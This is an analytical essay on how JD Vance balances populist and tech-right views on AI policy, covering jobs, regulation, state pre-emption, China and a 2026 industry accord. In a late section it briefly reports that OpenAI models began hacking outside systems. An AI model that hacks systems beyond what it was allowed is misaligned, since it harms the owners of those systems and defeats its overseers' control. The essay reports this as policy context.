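# JD Vance between the populist right and the tech right on AI policy

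## The two camps and Vance's ties to each

JD Vance became Vice President in January 2025, after two years as a senator for Ohio. Two groups in Donald Trump's coalition want different things from artificial intelligence, and Vance has ties to both. The populist right consists of conservatives who put workers, borders, family and religion before corporate interests and distrust large technology companies. Its most outspoken figure on AI is Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist and host of the *War Room* podcast. The tech right consists of technology investors and founders who back Trump and favour fast AI development with little regulation, among them Peter Thiel, Marc Andreessen, Elon Musk and David Sacks. Vance told a summit of technology investors in March 2025 that he was "a proud member" of both groups. Walter Russell Mead's *The Rise of the Tech Hamiltonians* places the remark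 in a long American history of bargains between business and populism.

The alliance is recent. Mead recalls that in 2016 Thiel stood out among technology leaders for endorsing Trump, while Andreessen called Hillary Clinton the "obvious choice". At Trump's second inauguration, the heads of Meta, Amazon, Google and Apple stood with his inner circle in the Capitol Rotunda. Bannon predicted in an interview that weekend that his side would prevail over the billionaires (Inskeep, 2025, *Steve Bannon says MAGA populism will win*).

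### What each side wants

Populists expect AI to displace American workers and to remake the economy around a few large companies. Their proposed remedies are less developed than their concerns. Luke Nicastro (2026), in *How AI Is Splitting the Right*, an article for The American Conservative, finds them vaguest on labour, a subject that makes Republicans uncomfortable. The tech right expects abundance. According to Kate Gage (2026) in *The AI factions*, a guide to the groups fighting over AI policy, it also believes that regulation entrenches dominant firms and helps China, and that one federal law should override state AI laws.

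Pre-emption matters because Congress has passed no general AI law, so most binding rules come from the states. Populists tend to defend the states' power to act, above all to protect children, and many want limits on minors' access to chatbots. The tech right objects that a start-up cannot comply with fifty sets of rules, though few on that side argue against protecting children.

Data centres, the warehouses of servers used to train and run AI models, have made the dispute local. Populists want to restrict their construction, but Trump called what they produce "LIQUID GOLD" in a post that Nicastro quotes. In the November 2026 elections, voters went against the industry in 40 of 41 local ballot measures on data centres, by Gage's count. Almost twenty of the measures were in Ohio, Vance's state.

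Skilled immigration divided the camps before Trump returned to office. AI companies recruit many engineers from abroad, often on H-1B visas, which let employers hire skilled foreigners for a limited term. Populists regard the practice as a way to undercut American workers. In December 2024 Trump chose Sriram Krishnan, an investor from Andreessen's firm, as a senior AI adviser. Krishnan's support for skilled immigration set off a public fight in which Musk defended the visas and Bannon attacked them. Brady (2026) recalled the fight in *Senior AI Advisor to Leave Trump Administration*, as Krishnan was preparing to leave in June 2026.

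Both camps fear China but disagree about how policy should respond. The tech right's main reason for regulating lightly is a race with China. Bannon wants to deny China American chips and technology first, and then regulate at home. Some social conservatives don't think the race should guide policy at all. Michael Toscano, who directs the Family First Technology Initiative, has complained that Americans are being asked to give up a happier future for their children for the sake of the race.

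### Where two camps are too few

Nicastro divides the right into three camps on AI. The Skeptics, who are mostly religious and populist conservatives, see more danger than opportunity in rapid development. He names Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri and Governors Ron DeSantis of Florida and Spencer Cox of Utah as examples. The techno-optimists want rapid development and, in his judgement, "occupy the commanding heights" of the administration. He places a business-minded group between the two, whose members could move towards the Skeptics if voters turned strongly enough against AI. A two-camp division omits this middle group, which may decide the contest because neither wing can pass much without it.

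Other observers divide the field differently. Elizabeth Troutman Mitchell, a White House correspondent, told Bannon in January 2026 that four coalitions were competing for the president's attention. She described one coalition of accelerationists, who want AI built as fast as possible, led by Andreessen, and three others united against it (Perrotta 2026, *Daily Signal Reporter Discusses White House's AI Divide With Steve Bannon*). Even single organisations can be hard to place. Nicastro calls the Alliance for a Better Future a socially conservative group and quotes one of its advisers on the Skeptics' side, whereas Gage calls it "pro-AI" and counts it among the tech right's allies. Either one of them has misclassified the group, or it wants moral safeguards and still spends money on the industry's preferred candidates.

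Positions on chip exports do not fit any of these schemes. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, favours selling AI chips to China. Analysts at the American Enterprise Institute and the Hudson Institute, who are otherwise friendly to AI, oppose the sales, as Bannon does.

Populists also disagree about how much to restrict AI. Bannon wants limits on the technology itself. In October 2025 he signed a public statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability, until it has public support and scientists agree that it is safe. Cox and DeSantis have asked for less, chiefly protection for children and consumers and some control over data centres. Hawley is somewhere between them and Bannon. With Democratic co-sponsors, he has proposed barring companion chatbots for minors, requiring employers to report jobs lost to AI, and requiring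 federal evaluation of the most advanced systems. A White House could give Cox most of what he wants on chatbots without slowing any AI company or meeting any of Bannon's demands.

### Bannon, Thiel, Andreessen, Musk and Sacks

Bannon objects to the owners of AI as much as to AI itself. Mead quotes him saying on his podcast, "I'm not gonna kowtow to Zuckerberg," before dismissing Bezos, Musk and Google too. He grants that AI could bring large benefits but calls its downside a "bottomless pit", and he does not trust Silicon Valley to decide for the country.

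Thiel, who co-founded PayPal and the data-analysis company Palantir, is more ambivalent about AI than his place in the tech right suggests. In 2018 he called cryptocurrency libertarian and AI communist, arguing that AI lends itself to central control. In June 2025 he told Ross Douthat of The New York Times that AI was perhaps as important as the internet had been in the late 1990s, and that the alternative to pursuing it was stagnation. He also worries that fear of AI could become the pretext for a world government.

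Andreessen, co-founder of the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, has the simplest position of the five. In his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* of October 2023, he wrote, "We believe any deceleration of AI will cost lives." He presents himself as a defender of "Little Tech", his firm's name for start-ups as opposed to the largest companies. Gage reports that he and his partner Ben Horowitz each gave $25 million to Leading the Future, a network of super PACs (committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections) that campaigns for light regulation. When Pope Leo XIV asked AI developers to weigh the ethical and spiritual side of their work, Andreessen replied with a mocking meme. Chronicles' *MAGA's Transhumanist Tension* recounts the episode and describes him as "a close ally of Vance".

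Musk does not fit neatly into the tech right. He signed an open letter in March 2023 calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI models, supported a California safety bill in 2024 that most of the tech right fought, and has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at ten to twenty per cent. He also founded xAI, which competes to build the most powerful models. He left DOGE, the government cost-cutting drive he ran, in May 2025, fell out with Trump within days over a budget bill, and was back at the White House as a dinner guest that November. He has had no known formal role in AI policy since leaving DOGE, and it is hard to establish how much informal influence he keeps. His feud with Bannon has been constant. New Lines Magazine's *Steve Bannon and Elon Musk Are Battling for the Soul of Trumpism* quotes Bannon describing "huge, almost unbridgeable differences" between their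 factions.

Sacks, an investor and podcast host, was the White House's "czar" for AI and cryptocurrency until 26 March 2026, when he left the job to co-chair the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, Reuters reported. The council gives advice but cannot make rules. Its first thirteen members were almost all current or former chief executives of large technology companies, according to Taylor (2026), in *White House Announces PCAST Members*. Nicastro's contacts thought Sacks's exit had left something of a vacuum on AI. However, CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* still described him in September 2026 as Trump's top adviser on the subject.

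Sacks's views stayed the same after his title changed. Moriarty (2026), in *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China*, reported his warning in June 2026 that over-regulation could cost the United States its lead over China, which he put at six to nine months. That September, he told CBS News, "I think this is becoming a panic," referring to the alarm about AI. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, had helped start the alarm by resigning from the AI company Anthropic, and Sacks suggested that the resignation was "orchestrated", as Hallas (2026) recounts in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*.

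### Two gatherings of the populist side

Hostility to AI companies ran deep at the September 2025 National Conservatism conference in Washington, a yearly meeting of the nationalist right. The speakers included Hawley and Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, who likened technology founders to the Founding Fathers. Geoffrey Miller, a psychology professor at the University of New Mexico, told Sankar that the AI industry shared almost nothing with national conservatism and that its people were mostly "globalist, secular, liberal, feminized transhumanists" who wanted mass unemployment. Toscano proposed that conservatives learn from labour unions, which have long experience of resisting new machinery. Some speakers thought society could benefit from AI under the right controls. But Bannon closed the conference with his warning about the bottomless pit, and the crowd applauded. WORLD's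 *The right's looming war over AI* described the rift between the tech right and social conservatives as a "gaping chasm".

A year later, on 15 September 2026, Bannon took the argument to a mixed audience at the Pro-Human Assembly in Washington, where he and Bernie Sanders, the left-wing senator from Vermont, spoke one after the other. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against the risks of advanced AI, organised the event. *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit* (Curi, 2026) quotes Bannon as saying, "The American citizens are not gonna be supplicants to the oligarchs anymore." Sanders attacked the same companies, but he wanted Trump to negotiate a treaty with Xi Jinping to pause advanced AI, while Bannon wanted to "quarantine" the whole AI industry from the Chinese Communist Party.

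They also disagreed about method. Sanders favours legislation, while Bannon thinks a law would take too long and would rather have Trump act by executive order (Shepard and Birnbaum, 2026, *AI Fears pair Bernie with Bannon*). Bannon's preference leaves the populists' programme dependent on Trump, but that same week Trump dismissed fears of a threatening superintelligence as a hoax and promised to allow no slowdown, according to CBS News' *Trump vows to form "AI Force"*.

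Writers disagree about whether the coalition is still an alliance. Basu (2026), in *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda*, calls it a marriage of convenience that has proved "remarkably durable". The New Atlantis' *The Tech–Trad Alliance* declares the partnership of technologists and traditionalists over after one year, with the technology sector's priorities in control. Both may be right, since the populists have stayed in Trump's coalition but have mostly lost on AI.

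### Vance's ties to both sides

Vance's standing with populists began with *Hillbilly Elegy*, his June 2016 memoir about his family in Middletown, Ohio, a declining steel town. Readers took it as an explanation of the voters who were turning to Trump, although Vance opposed Trump that year. After entering the Senate in January 2023, he worked with Democrats against large companies more often than most Republicans did. He sponsored a rail-safety bill with Sherrod Brown after a train carrying toxic chemicals derailed in East Palestine, Ohio, and a bill with Elizabeth Warren to recover pay from the executives of failed banks. More relevant to AI, in February 2024 he called for the break-up of Google and praised Lina Khan, the Biden administration's competition regulator, whom much of Silicon Valley detested. He also spoke at the National Conservatism conferences of 2019, 2021 and 2024.

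Vance's ties to the tech right date to 2011, when he heard Peter Thiel speak at Yale Law School, where he was a student. Thiel argued that ambitious graduates were competing for prestigious jobs while technological progress stalled. Vance later described the talk as the most significant moment of his time there. In 2016 he joined Mithril Capital, an investment firm Thiel had co-founded, and he left the following year for a fund that invested in start-ups outside the coastal cities. In 2019 he co-founded his own firm, Narya Capital, in Cincinnati. It raised about $93 million for its first fund, and its backers included Thiel, Marc Andreessen and Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google.

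Thiel then paid for much of Vance's entry into politics. In March 2021, before Vance announced his Senate run, Thiel gave $10 million to Protect Ohio Values, a super PAC supporting him. He raised the total to about $15 million during the 2022 campaign, and Sacks added around $1 million. Thiel also brought Vance to meet Trump in Florida early in 2021, and Trump's endorsement in April 2022 was key to Vance's win in a crowded primary. Some commentators trace Vance's AI policy to these donors.

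In 2024, people from both camps pressed Trump to choose Vance as his running mate. Sacks and Musk did so from the tech right, and Donald Trump Jr. and the broadcaster Tucker Carlson from the populist right. In March 2025, Vance also became finance chair of the Republican National Committee, which put him in charge of the party's fundraising.

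## Vance's case that AI can serve both workers and industry

Vance set out his case in two speeches early in 2025. He gave the first at the AI Action Summit in Paris on 11 February, where he warned government leaders and technology executives that excessive regulation could kill a new industry. He also promised that the administration would keep AI on a "pro-worker growth path". He expected workers to share the rewards through higher wages and better benefits, but did not explain what would make employers pay the higher wages. Boston Global Forum's *Four Pillars Roundup* (2025) reprints a passage in which he said that AI "will never replace human beings".

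A journalist wrote that the speech exposed a tension between techno-optimists and the populist right. Vance replied on 18 March at the American Dynamism Summit, which Andreessen Horowitz organised. NOTUS's *JD Vance Tries to Bridge the Divide Between Tech and Populism* described the reply as an attempt to reconcile people like Musk with people like Bannon.

### The argument of the American Dynamism speech

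In *Remarks by the Vice President at the American Dynamism Summit* (Vance, 2025), he traces both groups' grievances to the same cause, forty years of government that misunderstood globalisation. Leaders thought that rich countries could keep the design of products and send the manufacturing elsewhere. But the places that made things became good at designing them too. Shipbuilding was his example: America now builds about five commercial ships a year, while China builds more than the rest of the world combined. Leaders also failed to see what cheap labour was doing to firms at home. From there the argument runs in five steps:

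1. Cheap labour, whether it comes from offshoring or immigration, weakens a firm's incentive to innovate.
2. Innovation makes workers more productive.
3. Higher productivity raises wages.
4. AI augments more work than it replaces.
5. Populists and technologists therefore want the same policy, one that makes cheap labour harder to get and innovation easier.

Supporters call the conclusion techno-populism. The policies Vance described, none of them specific to AI, were tariffs, a crackdown on illegal immigration, cheaper energy, fewer regulations and tax relief for firms that invest in equipment, research and factories.

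Vance agreed with the populists on one important point, that work matters for more than the money. He recalled a Silicon Valley dinner in 2016 or 2017 where he had worried aloud that people who lost their jobs would lose their sense of purpose even if someone replaced their income. The chief executive of a multibillion-dollar company told him that "digital, fully immersive gaming" would fill the gap, and Vance's wife texted him under the table that they had to leave. The story got a laugh, but it also commits him to the view that a government cannot make up for mass job loss by sending people cheques, so his case depends heavily on AI leaving people in work.

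### Cheap labour and innovation

Vance called cheap labour a "drug" that too many American firms had become addicted to. A firm that can hire cheaply has less reason to buy a better machine. He said that productivity had stagnated in nearly every country that imported large amounts of cheap labour, and he named Canada and Britain. This is weak evidence, since the United States has also taken in many low-paid immigrants and its productivity has grown faster than either country's.

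Vance could have used better evidence from the bracero programme, which brought Mexicans to the US for seasonal farm work until the government ended it in 1964. In *Immigration Restrictions as Active Labor Market Policy*, Michael Clemens, Ethan Lewis and Hannah Postel (2018) found that growers then turned to machines where suitable ones existed, much as Vance would predict in the first step of his argument. However, they found no resulting rise in the wages of American farm workers, so the third step did not hold in that case.

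One of Vance's own examples is also hard to square with his claim that technology mostly augments workers. He said that higher wages at McDonald's mean more ordering kiosks, and that it is good for companies to innovate when they lack cheap labour. But a kiosk takes orders that a cashier used to take, so the incentive he describes is to manage with fewer workers. He answered that automation can keep a factory in America that would otherwise close or move abroad. He argued that a tariff combined with robotics and cheap energy has a "multiplying effect" on American workers, and pointed to 9,000 new jobs in the car industry the month before, though that was a single month's figure and the administration was only a few weeks old.

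### Productivity and wages

Few people dispute that innovation raises output per worker, but it is much less certain that the extra output raises workers' pay. *Politicians need to take AI progress seriously*, from the policy newsletter Slow Boring, criticizes Vance for answering a question about human obsolescence by saying that productivity is good, "an answer he would roast someone for offering on trade". The comparison is fair because economists defended trade by saying it made the country richer, and Vance complained in his March speech that factory workers had still lost their income and their place in a community.

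The labour movement attributes the gap between pay and productivity growth to workers' weak bargaining power. The Economic Policy Institute's *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI* argues that workers need "countervailing power" as employers adopt AI. The institute, a think tank close to the unions, has calculated that American productivity rose by about 62 per cent between 1979 and 2020, while a typical worker's hourly pay rose by 17.5 per cent after inflation. Anna Stansbury and Lawrence Summers (2018), in *Productivity and Pay*, found that an extra percentage point of productivity growth went with 0.7 to 1 point of extra growth in pay. Both findings can be true if productivity still pushes pay up while something else, perhaps weaker unions, holds it down. On that reading, Vance is right that productivity growth helps workers, but he can't assume that they will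 get most of the gain.

In March 2025 Vance had a mechanism in mind, though he left it mostly implicit. Tariffs and border enforcement keep labour scarce, which gives workers leverage and could raise wages without new unions. But an AI system can itself be cheap labour, and neither policy stops an American firm from buying an AI agent's work for less than it would pay a person. A populist who accepts Vance's argument about cheap foreign labour therefore has a reason to be wary of AI too, even without sharing Bannon's wider hostility to automation.

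Technology investors sometimes reply that people will gain as customers. Webull's *JD Vance Says AI Could Create Massive Wealth* reports that Cathie Wood, chief executive of ARK Invest, has raised the possibility that companies will pass their savings on through lower prices. Lower prices would help people who still have a wage, but would do little to address the loss of purpose that worried Vance at the dinner.

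### Cash machines and bank tellers

Vance's favourite example of technology augmenting workers is the cash machine. In the March speech he said people in the 1970s feared it would replace bank tellers, but that it made tellers more productive. He also said that more people now work in customer service in the financial sector than when the machine arrived, and that they earn more. Two months later, in an interview with Ross Douthat, he called the bank teller "the example I always give".

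The economist James Bessen found that the number of tellers in an average urban branch fell from 20 to 13 between 1988 and 2004. But the number of urban branches rose by 43 per cent, because branches had become cheaper to run and deregulation had made them easier to open. In a city that started with 100 branches and 2,000 tellers, cash machines alone would have cut the number of tellers to 1,300, but the 43 new branches would have brought it back up to 1,859. Across the country, teller employment held steady and even grew a little.

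The United States had about 600,000 bank tellers in the late 2000s. Customers then began to bank by phone and computer, and banks closed branches. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted about 364,000 tellers in 2022, almost 40 per cent fewer, and projected a further 15 per cent decline over the following ten years.

Vance's wording in March 2025 avoids this problem, because customer service in finance is a broader category than bank tellers and can grow while teller jobs disappear. He also did not say whether his wage comparison accounted for inflation. His example accurately describes the first thirty years of the cash machine, but it is a poor guide to what happens when a later technology removes customers' reason to visit a branch.

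### AI agents and self-driving trucks

By 2026, AI agents, which carry out work in many steps with little supervision, could often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. This alone doesn't refute Vance. Cash machines also took over a whole task, but tellers kept their jobs because they had other work and banks wanted more branches. The effect on jobs depends on how much of a job remains and whether customers buy more of a service when it becomes cheaper. Agents are a harder case than cash machines because they may leave less of the job. Tellers who no longer counted out notes could move on to selling loans, which cash machines couldn't do, but an agent that can write code, answer customers and prepare documents may also be able to do a worker's next task.

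Andreessen disagrees. He discusses agents and coding tools at length in *Marc Andreessen on AI, California, and the Future of America* (Andreessen and Rogan, 2026), a May 2026 podcast, but still maintains that AI is better understood as an aid to thinking than as a replacement for people.

The employment figures so far fit Vance and Andreessen's view better than their critics'. EconoFact's *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs* (2026), a July podcast with the economist Jed Kolko, notes that AI had clearly affected share prices, investment and demand for electricity, but that its effects were barely visible in the labour market. In *Big Tech's negative take on AI economic future sparks questions*, Hallas (2026) reported in October that experts found the jobs picture far better than forecast, even in industries thought to be exposed to AI. That June, Garekar (2026), in *AI job losses, the scramble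 for answers in America*, had described workers losing their jobs to AI "at a visible scale" and public anger spreading. Both accounts can be true, since layoffs at well-known companies make news without moving national totals. Still, the figures don't establish that AI augments workers, because they would look much the same if most employers had yet to use agents seriously. Kolko's discussion also allows for more displacement as adoption spreads.

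The disagreement among conservatives became most concrete over truck driving. Douthat had asked Vance how people would respond to a sense of their own obsolescence. Vance replied that innovation does disrupt jobs but "more often facilitates human productivity as opposed to replacing human workers". The Institute for Family Studies' *J. D. Vance Is Right About the Promise of Autonomous Trucking* (2025) welcomed this answer and applied it to self-driving trucks. City Journal made the same case, noting that the company Aurora had just opened commercial self-driving truck routes in Texas, with a human operator still on board for the time being.

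Brad Wilcox, a sociologist of the family, sees a "looming threat" to drivers. In a report with Grant Martsolf, he had named trucking one of the best private-sector jobs for supporting a family. His objection extends beyond unemployment, because a driver who finds other work at the same pay may still end up in a job that is worse for married life, a loss that productivity figures don't measure.

In June 2026, Hawley made the populist argument to the Teamsters, the union that represents many truck drivers. Axios' *Republican Sen. Josh Hawley rips AI "cheerleaders," backs Teamsters union agenda* (2026) reports "rousing applause" from the delegates. Advocates of self-driving vehicles replied that the technology would make roads safer and help an industry already short of drivers. The shortage is a good reason to expect few layoffs at first. But by Vance's own account of wages, a shortage gives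 drivers leverage to ask for higher pay, and self-driving trucks would end the shortage.

### Power for workers

Later in 2025, Vance was still "very skeptical" that AI would destroy everyone's job, according to NTD's *I Remain Very Skeptical AI Is Going to Destroy Everyone’s Job*, and the risks he listed were things like surveillance, fraud and censorship.

By July 2026 Vance's emphasis had changed. On Joe Rogan's podcast he made the cash-machine argument on a larger scale, comparing AI to the Industrial Revolution, which had displaced many jobs and created others. But he added that such periods had also produced severe inequality, and that the main question was whether ordinary people would have any control over the economic forces AI was releasing. He then posted a clip of the interview with a call to "give workers a say in what's going on", according to Webull.

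This revises Vance's March 2025 argument that productivity would raise wages more or less by itself, provided that the government kept out cheap labour. He still claimed that AI creates jobs, but he now argued that workers also needed power to share in its gains, which is close to what the unions had been saying.

He went further in a speech at Samford University in Alabama at the start of December 2026. Infox.ru's *Вэнс* (2026), a Russian account, reports that he warned progress in AI could turn Americans into something like hired slaves in their own country. RIA Novosti's *Вэнс предупредил, что ИИ может превратить американцев в "наемных рабов"* (2026) adds that he acknowledged the economic benefits but feared a sharp rise in inequality. Less than two years earlier, in Paris, he had expected workers to benefit from AI.

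Vance has not named a policy that would give workers this power. The Atlantic's *J. D. Vance's AI Doctrine* (June 2026) found no clear path from his ideas to policy. Nathaniel Persily, who co-directs the Stanford Law School AI Initiative, told the magazine that he was not surprised and that, as far as he could tell, no country yet had "a thought-out plan" for AI's effects on the labour force. That partly excuses the administration, but it excuses Vance less, because he had promised a path that favoured workers sixteen months earlier.

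The Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, recommends contracts negotiated for a whole industry in *Sectoral Bargaining Is Key to Protecting Workers During AI Transition*, arguing that high union membership alone is sometimes not enough. Garekar describes interest in Washington in having the government take stakes in AI companies. A public stake would share out some of the money, but it would give employees no say in how their employers use AI.

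Vance's record on union power is mixed. As a senator he opposed the PRO Act, a Democratic bill to strengthen unions and override state "right-to-work" laws, which let employees decline to pay union fees. He told Politico that it was "dumb" to hand power to union leaders who were hostile to Republicans, a remark OnLabor quotes in a critical review of his votes. By June 2026 Fox News' *Big labor's GOP capture* was calling him "a union guy" and linking him to a rail-safety bill and to compulsory arbitration of labour contracts. But Newsquawk's *US VP Vance says we are trying to lower interest rates* summarises him as saying that workers need a seat at the table, and that he has looked at pro-union legislation but has not pushed any yet.

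Vance could push a bill against long delays in negotiating union contracts. House Republicans defied their leadership and joined Democrats to pass it by 230 votes to 193, according to a report republished by the House Labor Caucus. The bill had no chance in the Senate or with Trump, according to the same report. Even if it became law, it would mainly help workers who had already formed a union, and most American workers don't have one.

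## Distrust of AI companies and the dispute over regulating them

Populists and technology investors both distrust the largest AI companies, but they disagree about what the law should do. Hawley and Bannon think companies with so much power need legal limits, but Andreessen and Sacks think the largest companies would use them to protect their position. Vance's complaints about the companies' motives and politics are consistent with either view, so he can make them to both audiences as long as he doesn't have to propose a remedy.

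Competition law is the remedy most likely to please both camps. When Vance called for breaking up Google in 2024, populists could agree because they thought Google was too powerful, and investors could agree because it competed with their start-ups. Wright (2024), in *J.D. Vance, the Tech Oligarchs’ Populist*, guessed that Vance's backers wouldn't mind seeing Google and Microsoft weakened. The Justice Department later asked a court to make Google sell its Chrome browser, but the judge refused in September 2025. Rules on AI itself divide the coalition more, and Vance has usually sided with the investors on them.

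### The regulatory-capture argument

Regulatory capture, as Vance's allies use the term, means large firms shaping regulation so that it burdens smaller rivals more than themselves. Vance made the argument at a Senate hearing in July 2024, four days before Trump chose him as running mate. Welch, an editor at the newsletter ChinaTalk, quotes him worrying that rules made "under duress from the current incumbents" would help those companies and not the American consumer. He repeated the suspicion in Paris as vice president. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* recalls his suggestion there that companies asking for rules might want to crush future competitors. The argument has four premises:

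1. The companies that ask for AI regulation already lead the field.
2. They ask for rules that suit them, whatever they say about safety.
3. Those rules cost a small company more, relative to its size, than a large one.
4. With fewer rivals, the leaders serve the public worse and gain more control over what people see.

Vance concluded that Congress should be slow to grant such requests and should encourage competition instead. He put particular hope in open-source AI, models that developers publish for anyone to copy and alter. According to Wright, Vance called open source "the answer" to left-wing bias in the big companies' models. A few months earlier, Google's Gemini had drawn Vikings and America's founders as black. People who could adapt a model themselves would not have to accept Google's choices.

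The companies' statements support the first two premises better than their actions do. The leaders of Microsoft, Google and OpenAI all said in 2024 that AI needed regulation. But when California legislators wrote an AI safety bill that year, SB 1047, OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and Anthropic gave it only qualified support after amendments. A company that wanted to use regulation against its rivals would have had good reason to support the bill, unless it wanted only rules of its own design.

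The third premise depends on how legislators write the law. The AI Now Institute's *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation* describes SB 1047 as aiming its documentation and review requirements at the largest AI companies. Investors replied that start-ups would suffer anyway, because many build on open models from large companies, and a company liable for what others did with its model might stop publishing it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, so its effect on start-ups was never tested.

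### Selfish motives and necessary rules

Vance returned to the argument on 14 September 2026, after several days of warnings from the industry's leaders. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had argued in an essay that AI companies must slow down to give themselves and governments time to find and reduce the dangers. Sam Altman of OpenAI had written that losing control of the future to AI would be "unacceptable" (Sunil (2026), in *JD Vance rejects calls to slow AI development*). Vance told reporters he felt "a little bit weird" about so many frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models, "begging the government to regulate them". He thought it looked like "a bit of a Trojan horse".

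IANS's *Vance questions AI firms' push for regulation* (2026) notes that Vance neither named a company nor explained what he thought the companies hoped to gain. His 2024 explanation fits a demand for licences or paperwork better than it fits Amodei's essay. A slowdown that applied to everyone would reduce Anthropic's sales too, although it might keep smaller rivals from catching up.

Even if Vance is right about the companies' motives, the rule they want may still be necessary. In the 1980s the chemical company DuPont supported international limits on CFCs, the gases that were damaging the ozone layer. It stood to profit from selling substitutes, but the limits were still needed. Suspicion of the companies is a good reason to read a draft law closely and to keep them from writing it, but it is weak evidence about whether AI is dangerous. The same suspicion applies to opponents of regulation.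 Wright pointed out that Thiel had invested heavily in open-source AI companies and that Musk had led the creation of an open-source chatbot, so both stood to gain from the policy Vance favoured.

Vance could fairly answer that he was asking for care. He also told the reporters that the administration wanted to "regulate smartly", and that Congress and the White House should agree on any rules so that they would last. Trump was much blunter the same day, describing efforts to limit the technology as part of a "SICK conspiracy", according to Global News' *Trump calls recent concerns about AI risks a "hoax"* (2026).

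By the end of the month, the case for regulation no longer depended on the companies' own claims. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a series of alarming safety failures and cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. That report supports Vance's distrust of AI companies, but it is stronger evidence for outside regulation than against it.

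### China and the cost of a pause

Reporters also asked Vance on 14 September about calls for a pause. He did not endorse one, and said the United States was in a long-term AI race with China and had to stay ahead. He had been more explicit in his May 2025 interview with Douthat, who asked whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know. He feared that if America paused and China did not, Americans might find themselves "enslaved" to AI under Chinese control.

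This is a strong argument against a pause that binds only American companies, but a much weaker one against an agreement that binds both countries, which is what Sanders wants. It has little bearing on rules that would barely slow AI development, such as limits on companion chatbots for children. Some cooperation has proved possible. During Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. Trump did not want to go much further, because "we're leading".

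A lead can also justify caution, since the country in front can delay somewhat and stay ahead. If Sacks is right that the American lead is six to nine months, the United States could delay a few weeks for testing and keep most of it, but a long pause would use it all up. Bannon's plan to deny China American chips would, if it worked, lengthen the lead and leave more time to regulate at home.

Vance's enthusiasm for open source was also hard to reconcile with his fear of China. In March 2024 the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence said that most models developed in China relied on Meta's open model Llama. Wright thought neither Vance nor Andreessen had a good answer to this problem. It has become less serious as DeepSeek and other Chinese companies have released strong open models of their own.

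### The fight over state laws

In May 2025, House Republicans added a ten-year ban on state AI regulation to Trump's budget bill. The tech right backed the ban, while Bannon, Hawley and a large group of Republican governors fought it. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee negotiated a five-year version with exceptions, then withdrew her support. She said that until Congress passed its own protections for children and for privacy, "we can't block states from making laws that protect their citizens" (quoted in NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, *Why the Trump Administration’s Latest Approach to AI Deregulation is Dangerous*). On 1 July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

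The Senate's removal of the ban on state AI laws from the budget bill was the populists' clearest victory on AI, and Vance had little to do with it. A vice president votes in the Senate only to break a tie. Vance broke one later that day to pass the bill without the ban, but every supporter of Trump's tax cuts had reason to want the bill passed, so his vote doesn't show what he thought of state AI laws.

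Supporters of pre-emption tried again that autumn, and failed to attach it to the annual defence bill. Trump then signed an executive order on 11 December 2025. A president cannot cancel a state law by order, so this one worked indirectly:

- The Justice Department would form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The Commerce Department would identify burdensome state laws and could withhold some broadband money from the states that had them.
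- Sacks and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, would draft a federal law to override state rules.

The order made some concessions to populists, since the draft law was not to override state protections for children or state rules on data centres. DeSantis and Bannon still objected. The tech right gained the federal government's support in court, but it did not get the single national rule it wanted, because Congress had passed no such law by December 2026.

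The order gave these tasks to other officials, so it is weak evidence of Vance's own position. He made his clearest statement on the method in September 2026, when he said that Congress and the White House should agree on rules "so that we actually are able to make it stick". An executive order lacks that permanence because the next president can revoke it.

### The Mythos warning

Vance sounded more worried in spring 2026. After a briefing on Mythos, an Anthropic model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, he reportedly warned AI executives about the security risks. Platformer, whose columnist disclosed that his fiancé works at Anthropic, wrote that the administration had "all but sneered" at AI safety a year earlier and was now reconsidering.

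Populists such as Hawley wanted the government to evaluate the most powerful models, while the tech right feared that evaluation would become a licensing requirement. In June, Trump signed an order on AI and cybersecurity. It told agencies to prioritise defending military and civilian government computer systems, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Stronger defences were a sensible response to a model that can break into computers, and the tech right had no reason to object to them, but they did not settle whether a company should need permission to release the next such model.

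The episode suggests that Vance does not dismiss every warning as a bid for advantage. Anthropic had an interest in presenting its product, Mythos, as powerful, yet he seems to have taken the danger seriously. He may have found Mythos's demonstrated ability to attack computers more persuasive than an essay about the pace of progress.

### The order and accord of 29 September 2026

On 29 September Trump met the heads of the largest AI companies at the White House and signed an accord with them. The other signatories were Amodei, Musk, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Under the accord, each company would set up internal controls, work with an independent auditor to check them, and form a board committee to study the auditor's reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding", which means no court can enforce it. Rugaber and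 colleagues observe that some of the companies were already taking some of these steps.

Vance praised the administration in his remarks that day for preferring to work with AI companies rather than regulate them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Two weeks earlier, he had wanted Congress and the White House to agree on lasting rules. House Speaker Mike Johnson attended the meeting, but the accord did not bind Congress or any future president.

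The tech right had the most reason to be pleased. Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, whereas Amodei called the accord only "a start". Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, doubted that the country should rely so heavily on companies to police themselves. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center, a research centre on the internet and society, argued that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks.

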